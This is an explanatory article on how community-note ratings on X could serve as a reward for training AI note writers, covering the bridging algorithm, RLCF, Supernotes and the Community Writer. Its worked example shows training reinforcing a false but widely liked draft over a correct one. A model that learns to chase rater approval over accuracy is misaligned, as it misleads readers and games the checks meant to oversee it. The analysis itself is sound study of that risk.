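# Training AI models to write community notes from raters' helpfulness ratings

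## How is a community note scored, and how does a model learn from a reward?

A community note is a short text, usually with a link to a source, that a volunteer proposes to add context to a social media post. Other volunteers rate the note, and the platform shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Twitter started a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Twitter is now X, and the programme is now called Community Notes. Meta, YouTube and TikTok have adopted their own versions.

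Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the first AI writer arrived on X on 2 September 2025. AI writers have proposed notes there ever since, but only human raters decide which of those notes the public sees.

The ratings can also be used to train the models that write the notes. This training rewards a model for winning approval across political camps, and it is an open question whether the model learns to be accurate or only to win approval. The answer depends on what the score measures and how training uses it.

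### From proposal to status

Suppose a post shows a flooded runway and claims that the picture is from this morning. A contributor, as X calls its volunteers, writes a note that says the picture dates from 2017 and cites the newspaper that first printed it. The note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings". Other contributors can see it as a proposal, but ordinary readers cannot.

Contributors who see the note can rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the scoring algorithm converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. They can also tick tags to give their reasons, such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language" (Li, De et al., 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*). Other tags cover weak sourcing or a missed point. Tags are optional, so a rater who thinks a note is false and one who only dislikes its tone can leave identical ratings.

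The algorithm computes a score from the ratings. A high score gives the note the status "Currently Rated Helpful", and X then displays it under the post. A low score makes it "Currently Rated Not Helpful". A note with a score in between stays at "Needs More Ratings". X states on its help page that its teams cannot edit notes.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 437,396 notes with about 35 million ratings, from late 2022 to July 2024, and found that only 10.0% of the notes were ever shown publicly. Many of the others get too few ratings. A note needs in effect at least 10 ratings to become helpful and at least 5 to become not helpful, according to Miller and colleagues of the team that runs the programme. In June 2026, 54% of the notes left at "Needs More Ratings" had fewer than 10. Contributors can write a note on a post that few people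 see, and nobody has to rate it.

A note can also lose its helpful status, since the algorithm recomputes the score as new ratings arrive. In the data of Chuai and colleagues, 30.2% of displayed notes later lost that status and disappeared. Display prompted new positive ratings from contributors whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author, and negative ratings from contributors with opposing records. X has tried to catch unstable notes before they appear. Under a change that X documented in March 2025, every note that meets the standard waits 30 minutes while more ratings come in, and a note can wait up to 180 minutes if a separate statistical model predicts that it will lose its status. Because a note's status can change within days, anyone who uses past outcomes as training data has to choose when to record them.

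### The bridging score

Birdwatch first used a supermajority rule, which passed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. A large enough group of like-minded raters could pass its own notes this way, and outside researchers warned that a coordinated group could abuse the rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced it with a bridging algorithm, and X still uses an extended form of that algorithm.

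The method is matrix factorisation. Imagine a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note, in which nearly every cell is empty (the median rater in the pilot had rated 8 notes). The algorithm assigns two numbers to each rater and two to each note, plus one number for the whole platform, and chooses them so that a short formula reproduces the filled cells as closely as possible:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

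The first term, μ, is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful. The term i_u is the rater's own leniency, which is high for someone who approves of nearly everything. The rater factor, f_u, places that person on the main line of disagreement among raters, and the note factor, f_n, represents which end of the line the note appeals to. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness of the note that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. This is the bridging score, and it is the same for every rater. Recommender systems commonly use formulas of this type to predict what a particular person will like. Wojcik and colleagues instead set aside the personal terms and used the shared intercept to score the note.

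The algorithm infers f_u from past ratings alone, without being given the rater's politics. It places raters along the line that best explains who disagrees with whom. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes this line as largely following left and right on X, with left-leaning raters at negative values and right-leaning raters at positive ones. Wojcik and colleagues gave each rater a single number because adding a second dimension cut the prediction error on held-out pilot ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. The basic formula may therefore capture little of a dispute that cuts across left and right, such as one between owners and critics of a cryptocurrency.

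The algorithm uses a penalty to divide a note's success between i_n and f_n, because the formula alone does not determine the split. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the squares of μ, i_u and i_n, plus 0.03 times the squares of f_u and f_n, so an intercept is penalised five times as heavily as a factor of the same size. Suppose raters at f_u = +0.8 rate a note 0.4 higher than μ alone would predict. A bridging score of 0.4 explains the difference with a penalty of 0.15 × 0.4², or 0.024. A note factor of 0.5 also explains it, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but with a penalty of only 0.03 × 0.5², or 0.0075. The best fit therefore puts most of the one-sided praise into f_n. If raters at −0.8 like the note just as much, the algorithm needs a higher i_n to fit both groups, because any f_n that raises the predicted rating for one group lowers it equally for the other.

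A second invented example shows the effect on a decision. In it, μ is 0.3, every i_u is zero, and each rater's factor is either +0.8 or −0.8. The example compares a note that appeals to both camps with one that appeals to only one camp.

| | Broad note | Partisan note |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging score, i_n | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Note factor, f_n | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Predicted rating from raters at +0.8 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
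| Predicted rating from raters at −0.8 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Plain average, camps split 50 to 50 | 0.720 | 0.450 |
| Plain average, camps split 90 to 10 | 0.752 | 0.770 |

The first predicted rating in the table is 0.3 + 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.76, and the others are calculated the same way. In an evenly split crowd, the broad note wins on both the plain average and the bridging score. When nine out of ten raters are at +0.8, the partisan note wins on the plain average, 0.770 to 0.752, although the other camp rejects it almost unanimously. (It takes the lead once the larger camp exceeds 87.5% of raters.) The broad note still wins on the bridging score, 0.42 to 0.15 in both crowds, because changing the mix of raters changes the averages but not i_n. With real data, however, the estimate of i_n would become less reliable as the smaller camp shrank.

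In 2022, a note was rated helpful if its bridging score was 0.40 or more and not helpful if it was −0.08 or less. By that standard, X would display the broad note, while the partisan note would stay at "Needs More Ratings". The 0.40 threshold describes the core of the method but is no longer a complete test. Documentation from March 2025 (X, 2025) describes several versions of the model that run in parallel on different subsets of the ratings, such as those from established or newer countries or on particular topics. A separate rule gives not-helpful status to notes that draw heavy disapproval from raters at both ends of the line.

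Some evidence suggests that the method finds notes with wider appeal. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues compared notes selected by matrix factorisation with notes selected by simpler baselines. Democrats found the algorithm's choices about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten points more. The respondents were not Birdwatch contributors, so the result is evidence about readers as well as raters.

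Li and Bakker point out that the penalty on i_n stays constant however many people rate a note, while the evidence that pushes i_n away from zero grows with every rating. A good note with few ratings therefore scores lower than the same note would with many. A model trained on past scores learns partly from how good the notes were and partly from how many people rated them, which depends on how prominent the post was and how early the note went up.

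### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, drawing one, and repeating. Its earlier training has taught it grammar, facts and a general manner of answering, and post-training adjusts it for one job. The simplest way to do this is imitation, in which developers collect notes that reached helpful status and train the model to make those texts more probable. Another way is comparison, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked. Training by reward uses a numerical score for each text the model writes, so it needs no example to copy.

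In training for note-writing, the policy, which is the model being trained, would receive the post about the flooded runway and draft several different notes. Each draft would get a score. An update to the model's internal numbers would then make drafts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. This would repeat over many thousands of posts. If drafts that open with the date of the photograph keep scoring better than drafts that open with a rebuke, the policy would come to open with the date, even if no one had written that rule down or noticed it.

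Real raters cannot easily supply the score. A live note needs about ten raters, who take some time to find, and a training run may need hundreds of thousands of scores, most of them for drafts that nobody would want to publish. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on past texts and people's ratings of them, and use its predictions instead. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is one of the standard ways to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Li and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), in which the reward would be a prediction of i_n.

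A reward model is a statistical guess, and it is most trustworthy about texts like those it has seen. A policy that drifts far from ordinary notes may reach strange drafts to which the reward model gives high marks for no good reason. Developers usually add a penalty for distance from the starting point, so that the policy maximises

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is normally the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes drafts written by the policy, divides each draft's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. The divergence is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the policy concentrates on texts that the starting model would seldom have written. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of distance.

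With this penalty, the optimal model gives each draft a probability equal to its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes two drafts equally often, and their rewards are the bridging scores of the broad and the partisan note, 0.42 and 0.15. With β at 1, training to the optimum would move the odds only to about 57 to 43 in favour of the broad draft. With β at 0.1, the broad draft would come up about 94% of the time, and with β at 0.01, practically always. The developer's choice of β therefore determines whether a gap of 0.27 in predicted approval leads to a slight preference for the broad draft or to the model writing it almost exclusively.

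Suppose that both drafts score 0.42 and that one of them contains a false date. Their reward terms are identical, so training leaves them equally likely whatever β is. If the false draft scores 0.45 because it reads a little more smoothly, training favours it. The penalty helps somewhat by keeping the policy close to a starting model that may have been fairly truthful, but it only limits how far the policy moves in the direction the reward sets.

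### Where truth can enter the score

The formula for a predicted rating has no term for whether the note is true. A note's truth affects i_n only through how raters rate it. Suppose one rater opens the link under the runway photograph, finds the picture in a newspaper from 2017 and marks the note helpful. Another finds the tone fair and marks the note helpful without opening the link. Both ratings are entered in the table as a 1.

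Wojcik and colleagues recognized that this can go wrong in two ways. A well-sourced note can fail because people find its wording combative or hard to read, and a note with a weak factual basis can succeed because it fits what large groups already believe. Bridging deals with part of the second problem. If only one camp believes the error, approval comes from one end of the line, f_n accounts for most of it, and the bridging score stays low. Bridging does not lower the score of a note whose error both camps believe, or whose error nobody in either camp has a reason to check. An accurate note can also score low when one camp rejects the facts, because the formula treats it the same way as the partisan note in the table.

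X's algorithm has something closer to a check on accuracy, which uses the optional tags. According to X's documentation, if the tag for incorrect information is surprisingly common among raters who were predicted to be unlikely to use it on that note, the note must clear a higher threshold, and a strong enough signal blocks it from helpful status. This is sensible, because a complaint from someone with no apparent motive to complain is probably more informative than one from an opponent. Still, the check depends on raters noticing the mistake, and they tend to miss convincing ones.

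The algorithm also uses agreement to select its raters. In the 2022 version, it ran the factorisation once to get provisional statuses, then checked each rater's early ratings against them. The second and final run excluded raters who matched the provisional status less than 66% of the time, as well as people whose own notes had done poorly. These filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. They reduce noise by keeping out careless and hostile raters, but they could also exclude someone who was right when most others were wrong, because the algorithm can check ratings only against the crowd's overall judgement.

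The gap between approval and truth may not matter much for human writers. Most of them presumably write about things they know or care about, and many would be embarrassed to publish a false correction even if it scored well. A policy in training has no comparable incentive to be accurate, because only the score and the penalty that ties it to its starting point shape it. Li and colleagues, who proposed training on the score, list persuasive but inaccurate notes first among the risks. Past ratings can show whether helpful notes have tended to be accurate while people wrote nearly all of them, but it is harder to tell whether that would still hold for notes from a model trained to raise i_n.

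## How would ratings be turned into a reward?

Li and colleagues posted their proposal in June 2025 and later published it in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. The group proposed a design without training a model or running an experiment. Four of the nine had helped build most of the design's parts in an earlier system called Supernotes, which shows how the design would work and where it is weak.

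### The proposal

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a fairly small group of people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. RLCF would instead use ratings from the whole Community Notes population. A reward model would predict how several kinds of raters would rate a draft, for example a lenient one on the left and a strict one on the right. Training would use the draft's expected bridging score, calculated from those predictions, as the reward.

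It would be simpler to train a model that reads a draft and predicts its bridging score in one step. Li and colleagues prefer to predict individual ratings first because they want the reward to reflect the variety of views in the community, but they don't argue for the choice in detail. One practical reason for it is that there are far more ratings than notes to learn from. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, worked with X's public files from June 2025, which held about 133 million ratings but only 1.9 million notes. A model of single ratings therefore has about 70 times as many training examples as a model of scores.

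A past score also depends on who happened to see the note and how many of them rated it, whereas a developer can show every draft to the same simulated raters. Separate predictions show why a score is low. A note can score 0.15 because no rater finds it especially helpful, or because half find it very helpful and half find it unhelpful, and these two notes need different revisions.

Li and colleagues suggest an extra reward, on top of the expected score, for drafts that have an unusual style or that frame or research the question in a new way, with notes by human writers as examples. They think that a policy trained on the expected score alone would quickly settle on a safe, bland kind of note and write little else. Variety is useful because raters can only rate notes that someone writes. If every note follows one formula, no one can learn from the ratings that another would have worked better.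 The penalty for distance from the starting model slows the loss of variety, but it does not lead the policy towards styles that the starting model seldom used.

Li and colleagues leave open how to measure novelty and how much weight to give it. A developer might score each draft by how little it resembles earlier notes. But a draft with an invented statistic could score well on that measure, so a novelty reward would need a separate check on truth. The proposal mentions models that query databases and verify sources as they write, but they would still learn from the community's ratings.

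### Supernotes

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) started from posts on which volunteers had proposed notes but none had reached helpful status. One post said President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One note said he lacked the authority and cited the Supreme Court's ruling on student loans. Another said much the same in a dismissive tone, and a third mentioned a plan to remove medical debt from credit reports. The paper's system merged the useful parts into one neutral note.

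For each post, the system uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to generate 100 candidate notes. The prompt contains the post and a varying selection of its existing notes, with their ratings and tags. It also includes instructions to seek consensus among raters with diverse opinions and not to make up new facts.

A second model predicts how a particular rater would rate a particular note. It is a ten-layer neural network that takes 512 numbers representing the post's text, 512 representing the note's text, and two that X's algorithm has estimated for the rater, the rater factor and leniency. De and colleagues trained and tested the network on 2.1 million ratings, which they sorted by date, keeping the newest tenth for testing.

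To score a candidate, the system draws a random jury from all the raters on record and predicts each juror's rating. De and colleagues sample each rating from the model's predicted probabilities, so a juror with a 60% chance of marking the note helpful does so six times in ten. If the system always took the most likely rating, that juror would always mark the note helpful, and a jury of such people would look unanimous. Switching to sampling cut the average error in the predicted bridging score from 0.16 to 0.09. X's algorithm has already estimated the jurors' factors and leniencies, so the system can solve the rating formula for the candidate's i_n and f_n. The candidate with the highest i_n becomes the Supernote.

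Filters remove candidates that are argumentative or speculative, that run over 280 characters, or whose links are broken or did not appear in the original notes. Broken links accounted for the most rejections, at 8%. No filter checks whether a link supports the claim next to it, and De and colleagues list such a check as future work. The system takes its facts from the volunteers' notes, so it can repeat errors in them.

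In the test, 42 people in the United States, recruited in equal numbers from left and right, each judged notes on 12 posts from a pool of 100. For each post, they saw the Supernote and the best existing note without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On the scale from 0 to 1, they rated it 0.76 on average and the existing note 0.58. The Supernote's bridging score was 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing note.

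De and colleagues included only posts for which the system predicted a bridging score above 0.40, so the average of 0.32 fell clearly short. Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself, since each note got only about five ratings, from people answering a paid survey. But the method also makes a shortfall more likely, because a system that picks the best of 100 candidates by an imperfect prediction tends to pick one whose prediction is too high. Training on the same prediction would repeat that kind of selection at every step.

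In a follow-up, 20 participants preferred Supernotes to randomly chosen candidates from the same language model 61.5% of the time. So the simulated jury adds something, but probably less than merging several notes into one does.

Participants in the main test also answered five questions about each note's sources, clarity, coverage, context and tone. Supernotes did better on all five. None of the questions was about whether the note was true. De and colleagues based the questions on X's tags and put the tag for incorrect information under the statement that the note "provides important context". A participant who suspected an error could mark the note down but had no direct way to say why.

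### One training step with four drafts

Supernotes uses a score to select among drafts without changing the model that writes them, whereas RLCF would use the same kind of score to train that model. Suppose a post says that murders in a city doubled last year, but police records show they rose 8%. The model writes four drafts. Draft A gives the correct figure and attacks the poster's record. Draft B gives the correct figure and a link to the police records. Draft C says that murders fell and cites a real report about a different year. Draft D says only that the data are provisional.

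The reward model predicts how left-leaning and right-leaning raters would rate each draft. If half the jury is on each side, equally far from the centre, and nobody is unusually lenient, the two camps' viewpoint terms cancel and the bridging score is the average predicted rating minus μ. With μ at 0.3, draft A's score is (0.80 + 0.45)/2 − 0.3 = 0.325.

| Draft | Left | Right | Bridging score | Difference from the mean (0.379) |
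|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, hostile | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.325 | −0.054 |
| B: correct, with link | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.425 | +0.046 |
| C: false, with real report | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.490 | +0.111 |
| D: data provisional | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.275 | −0.104 |

The update makes drafts like B and C more likely and drafts like A and D less likely. The bridging score works as intended on A, which loses its support on the right because it attacks the poster. But the update reinforces the false draft C most strongly, about 2.4 times as strongly as B, because both camps like it, it has a link, and the report behind the link exists.

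C gets this reward only if raters miss the error. Suppose some of them open the report, notice the year and mark the note not helpful. If slightly more than 8% do so, C's score falls below B's. If about 19% do so, it falls below the group's mean, and training starts to discourage notes like C. A minority of careful raters can therefore be enough, provided that the reward model predicts their ratings. A model like the one in Supernotes would struggle to do this, because it receives the text of the post and the note but not the contents of the linked page. It could learn that raters are wary of certain wordings or websites, but it can't tell that this report covers the wrong year.

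The example ignores the algorithm's shrinkage of scores towards zero. With the same balanced jury for every draft, shrinkage would reduce all four scores in the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. Prediction error is a bigger worry. C leads B by 0.065, which is less than the average error of 0.09 in Supernotes, so a model of that quality could easily rank two such drafts in the wrong order.

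### Which record of approval to learn from

The Community Notes data offer other signals besides the bridging score. The simplest is a note's final status, which determines what the public sees but is crude. Under the basic thresholds, notes scoring 0.39 and −0.07 both stay at "Needs More Ratings", while a note scoring 0.41 counts as a success. Status also depends on rules that have little to do with the quality of the text. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying note helpfulness, describes one such rule, which returns a note to "Needs More Ratings" if the algorithm cannot find two tags that explain the outcome.

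The bridging score is finer, and anyone can compute it because X publishes the ratings and the code. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) both computed it with the core version of the algorithm. The score's main weakness as a reward is that it rises with the number of ratings even when the quality of the note stays the same.

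Comparing pairs of notes on the same post avoids some of these problems. Both notes answer the same claim, so a model that learns which one did better gets no credit just because a note is on a famous post. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF for a similar method, in which a model learns from citations to predict which of two scientific papers a research community received better. Pairs also have drawbacks: they do not record how much better one note did, they cannot show that both notes are bad, and the earlier note may have won only because it was earlier.

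Raters use tags to give reasons for their ratings. In *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, counted the tags on notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Of the not-helpful ratings on AI notes, 50.6% had the tag for a note that was not needed, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some of the rejected AI notes had corrected jokes. A training step that compares four drafts for one post cannot teach a model to leave that post alone unless writing no note is one of the options and has its own reward.

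Written suggestions would carry the most information. Li and colleagues imagine a rater who says that a note fits their own experience but that its statistic feels outdated. A model could revise the note immediately, and both versions, with their ratings, would become training material. X already has collaborative notes, which go through several versions, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* computes a separate bridging score for each version. A developer could use such scores to see whether a revision had helped. But a suggestion reflects one person's view, and following it may make the note less acceptable to other raters.

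Tags and written suggestions look more useful for teaching accuracy than any refinement of the score, because they are the only signals in this list that let a rater report a factual error. A developer could give these reports extra weight in the reward, as X's algorithm already does when it decides a note's status.

### Notes without a verdict and notes that come late

For most notes, all these signals are weak or missing. The R Street Institute counted 423,915 notes over the seven months it studied, including 31,464 by AI writers. About 71.5% of the AI notes and 79.5% of the human notes were still at "Needs More Ratings". Anyone who computes a success rate or a reward from these data has to decide how to count the notes that still need ratings.

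| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, as a share of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Helpful, as a share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

AI notes succeed twice as often as human notes on the first count, but only about 1.3 times as often on the second, where both success rates are much higher. The R Street Institute prefers the second count as a measure of quality, arguing that unreviewed notes should not count as failures.

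That reading is too generous to the AI notes. The Institute divides the undecided ones into those with too few ratings and those that a filter in the algorithm blocked because their support came mainly from one side. It puts only 7,040 AI notes in the first group. By its own percentages, about 22,500 AI notes were undecided, so more than 15,000 had so far failed to win support from both sides. If these count as failures, the success rate of the AI notes drops from 88.8% to about 26%. This estimate depends on the Institute's count of notes with too few ratings. If half of the undecided AI notes belonged in that group, the rate would be about 32%. The Institute gives no such breakdown for human notes, so we can't make the same correction for them.

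How developers treat undecided notes would also change what a policy learns. If they count these notes as failures, the policy learns to prefer posts that attract many raters, regardless of what it writes about them. If they drop undecided notes, the policy learns from only the fifth of AI notes that have a verdict. That excludes most of the notes that pleased one camp but not the other, which are the examples that could teach it what bridging requires.

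Timing distorts the ratings even among notes that get rated, because later notes tend to collect fewer of them. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, so on posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22. Li and Bakker found no evidence of such a gap when human and AI notes were posted at about the same time.

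In the full sample, 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes reached helpful status. When the notes were rescored using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, the AI notes had the higher average bridging score, 0.21 against 0.18. A reward based on helpful status would therefore have favoured the human notes, while one based on these common raters would have favoured the AI notes, even though the text of the notes was the same.

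A simulated jury deals with part of this problem, because every draft faces the same number of jurors at the same moment. But the model that simulates the jurors is still trained on ratings from people who chose which notes to rate. Supernotes then uses it to predict the ratings of randomly drawn raters, many of whom would never have looked at the note. De and colleagues mention that one could instead draw jurors who are likely to rate the note, or a more polarised jury for sensitive political posts. Each choice would give the same draft a somewhat different reward.

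### How well models predict raters

The rater model in Supernotes reached an AUC of 0.85 on held-out ratings. AUC is roughly the probability that a model assigns a higher chance of approval to a case that ended in approval than to one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure probably overstates how useful the model would be in training, because the model uses each rater's leniency, which makes approvals by lenient raters easy to predict. Leniency doesn't help to compare drafts in a training step, where the same jury rates all of them.

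In a more relevant test, the simulated jury had to pick the note with the highest actual score among those on a post. It was right 70% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. Its accuracy was 76% when a post had two notes and 49% when it had more than three. Drafts from a single policy would resemble one another more than notes by different volunteers do, so picking the best draft would probably be even harder.

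Developers could skip this training and ask a general language model to play the raters, but the evidence for that is discouraging. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities and tested whether models could separate comments in the top 5% by votes from those in the bottom 70%. Small models trained on each community's votes reached an average AUC of 0.74. Without such training, the best result was 0.62, from GPT-4o prompted with a description of the community and the preceding comment. Models given only plain instructions missed over 80% of the comments that the communities had valued.

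GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones show a similar gap. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied notes on Weibo, a Chinese platform where the company reviews notes centrally. They asked models to predict how many likes, comments and reposts a note would attract. The predictions of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had a correlation of 0.33 with the real numbers. A much smaller language model they trained on past notes reached 0.79, and training raised a small Qwen model from 0.05 to 0.77. Likes and reposts measure attention as well as approval, so the result only partly applies to helpfulness ratings. But it suggests that records of past reactions contain a lot of information that general models lack.

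Fan and colleagues also scored the notes for quality, including evidence and objectivity, and found almost no correlation between quality and engagement (0.068). A model trained on Weibo engagement could therefore become very good at predicting how people react to notes while learning almost nothing about which notes are good. Helpfulness ratings are presumably closer to quality than likes are, since X instructs raters to judge the note. How much closer would have to be measured separately, because a reward model can predict ratings accurately even if the ratings don't track quality.

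In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) had two Gemini models write the comments that 207 Reddit communities might make on news about the pandemic. Telling the models which community to imitate brought them much closer to its general mood, but helped little or not at all in predicting its attitude to a particular article. The share of attitudes predicted correctly went from 63% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 59% to 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reward model with this weakness might reflect that raters on the right tend to distrust a certain newspaper, yet still be poor at predicting which of four drafts they would accept.

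### Raters who try to sink good notes

A reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would also predict the dishonest ones. Nobody can observe the true helpfulness of real notes or the motives of real raters, so Truong and colleagues simulated both. They ran X's published algorithm on about 1.8 million simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40% of the truly helpful notes under the mildest assumptions, and more when raters were polarised or mostly rated their own side's notes.

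They then added bad raters, who vote down notes that they recognise as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordination, no helpful notes got through. When about 20% of raters coordinated to vote down only the helpful notes from one side, all of those notes failed, while notes from the other side did as well as before. A coordinated group of 5% could block nine in ten of the notes it targeted, depending on how polarised the other raters were and whose notes those raters chose to rate. X's filter for unreliable raters stopped working at these levels, because a large enough group of bad raters shifts the consensus the filter relies on.

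The simulation does not show that such groups exist. The public data contain more than a million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts. Real attackers would also recognise helpful notes less reliably than the simulated ones do. But a group that cares about one topic might need only a small share of all raters, if it made up enough of those who rate notes on that topic.

Training could make a successful attack last longer. Attackers now have to vote against each new note, but a reward model trained on their votes would learn to give a certain kind of correct note low scores. The policy would then write fewer such notes, even on posts the attackers never saw. Truong and colleagues suggest that a sharp fall in published notes from one side could be a warning sign, but it would be harder to interpret if AI writers had already stopped proposing those notes. Because RLCF predicts each rater's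 ratings separately, developers could leave suspicious accounts out of the training data and the jury, but they would first need a way to identify those accounts that doesn't rely on their disagreement with other raters.

Honest raters may also have a reason to adjust their votes. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), people who marked a note helpful may receive negative feedback if the note ends up rated not helpful, and X's filter drops raters who disagree with the outcome too often. Someone who wants their ratings to count is therefore safer guessing what other raters will think of a note than reporting a doubt only they have. If many raters do this, a reward model trained on their ratings learns partly from guesses about what will be popular.

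## Which systems already learn from community ratings?

SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, has trained one of them, CN Grok, to write community notes. CN Grok is part of the Community Writer, the largest AI writer on X. Miller and colleagues, who run the Community Writer, described it in September 2026 and released much of its code. CN Grok learned from past ratings, and the system also uses them to help choose which posts to answer, which drafts to submit and which notes to delete. Some other systems revise a note in response to raters' suggestions. In others, a model keeps written lessons from earlier cases but is otherwise unchanged.

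### Models trained on past notes

The Community Writer drafts notes with two models. Grok 4.20, a general model, gets a long prompt with instructions to consider whether a post is misleading and whether readers would value a correction. CN Grok gets a short prompt because it has had extra post-training on Community Notes data. Both models can search the web and X, open links, view images, and decline to write a note. CN Grok's prompt also lists the sources that X users suggested most when they requested a note.

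According to Miller and colleagues, CN Grok was trained to write helpful notes using information about what people had found helpful before. They wanted to improve its research, judgement and presentation. They do not say exactly what data the training used or how the model learned from it. SpaceXAI may have trained it to imitate helpful notes, to prefer the better of two notes, or to raise a predicted score. Three of the six authors also co-wrote the RLCF proposal with Li and colleagues, so training by reward is plausible, but this is a guess. Their account of the public code mentions training code for the models that choose posts, compare drafts and delete notes, but only a prompt for CN Grok.

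Whatever the training method, its stated target is approval, and Miller and colleagues describe no separate signal for whether a note is true. CN Grok may still have become more accurate, but they report no test of accuracy for the model or the whole system.

They also do not compare CN Grok's results with Grok 4.20's, although their system produces data for such a comparison. When both models write a note that passes every filter, the system submits CN Grok's, and on a random 10% of posts it may also submit Grok 4.20's. Fact-checking these pairs would give some direct evidence on whether training on approval changed accuracy. The evidence would be imperfect, because the two models get different prompts and the filters have already removed the drafts that looked worst.

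SpaceXAI has also trained a Grok model, the Helpfulness Rejector, to predict whether a note on a particular post will reach helpful status. It does much the same job as the reward model in the RLCF proposal, but the Community Writer uses it to filter drafts. Unlike the rater model in Supernotes, it predicts the outcome directly and can open the links in a note. It could therefore detect that the false draft about murder figures cites a report about the wrong year, but this would affect its prediction only if raters tend to catch such mistakes.

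### Choosing posts and drafts

Before any note is drafted, a small neural network called the Notable Post Model predicts whether a post will receive a helpful note from anyone. Its inputs include the post's text, its reposts and views, and the author's followers and history of notes. Dropping posts that few people will see saves volunteers' time and also concentrates the system on posts whose notes are likely to be approved. The largest feed that X offers to AI writers contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note reached helpful status, and 55.8% remained after the network filtered the feed.

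For each remaining post, CN Grok and Grok 4.20 each write up to three drafts. A text classifier called ClaimOpinion then picks the best draft from each model. X trained ClaimOpinion on past tags and statuses to predict whether raters will see a note as answering the post's claim without adding an opinion. It is based on a small language model that cannot open links. Other developers can also use ClaimOpinion to score their drafts before submitting them, through the note-evaluation service in X's API.

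The chosen drafts then go through several filters. Besides the Helpfulness Rejector, one filter compares each draft with the Community Writer's recent notes. Its prompt contains the 100 latest helpful notes and the 100 latest notes that raters rejected or that the system deleted because of their ratings. The filter may reject a draft only if it repeats a specific, identifiable pattern from the rejected or deleted notes. Including recent notes in the prompt lets the system respond to new ratings within days without further training.

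Another filter, the Screenshot Rejector, examines images of the post and of the pages the note cites. If a note dates the runway photograph to 2017, the cited page must show exactly the same photograph. This is the closest the system comes to checking a claim against evidence, though Miller and colleagues present all these filters as ways to find notes unlikely to reach helpful status.

The June 2026 counts show how much the system discards. Each column gives the number of posts, and a post can move from a larger feed to a smaller one as more users flag it.

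| Feed | Posts in feed | Kept by Notable Post Model | With a draft | With a submitted note | With a helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

In the XXL feed, the system submitted a note on about one in eight of the posts for which it had a draft. Selection this strict can change the published notes considerably, even when the model that writes them was not trained on ratings. It also makes the effect of CN Grok's training hard for outsiders to see, because every note that raters receive has already passed several checks that predict their approval.

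### Deleting notes after a few ratings

After submitting a note, the Community Writer continues to assess whether to keep it. Every 60 seconds, it fetches the latest ratings and uses a logistic regression, the Deletion Model, to estimate whether the note will reach helpful status. X supplies separate counts of ratings and tags for raters with negative, neutral and positive rater factors, so the Deletion Model can distinguish whether only one side dislikes a note or both do.

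The system can delete a note after three ratings if the model is very confident that it will fail, and it requires less confidence from the fifth rating on. This saves ratings for notes with a better chance. But a few hostile early raters might get an accurate note deleted before anyone else has considered it. The prompt for the recent-patterns filter can then include the deleted note as a failure, which may count against similar drafts.

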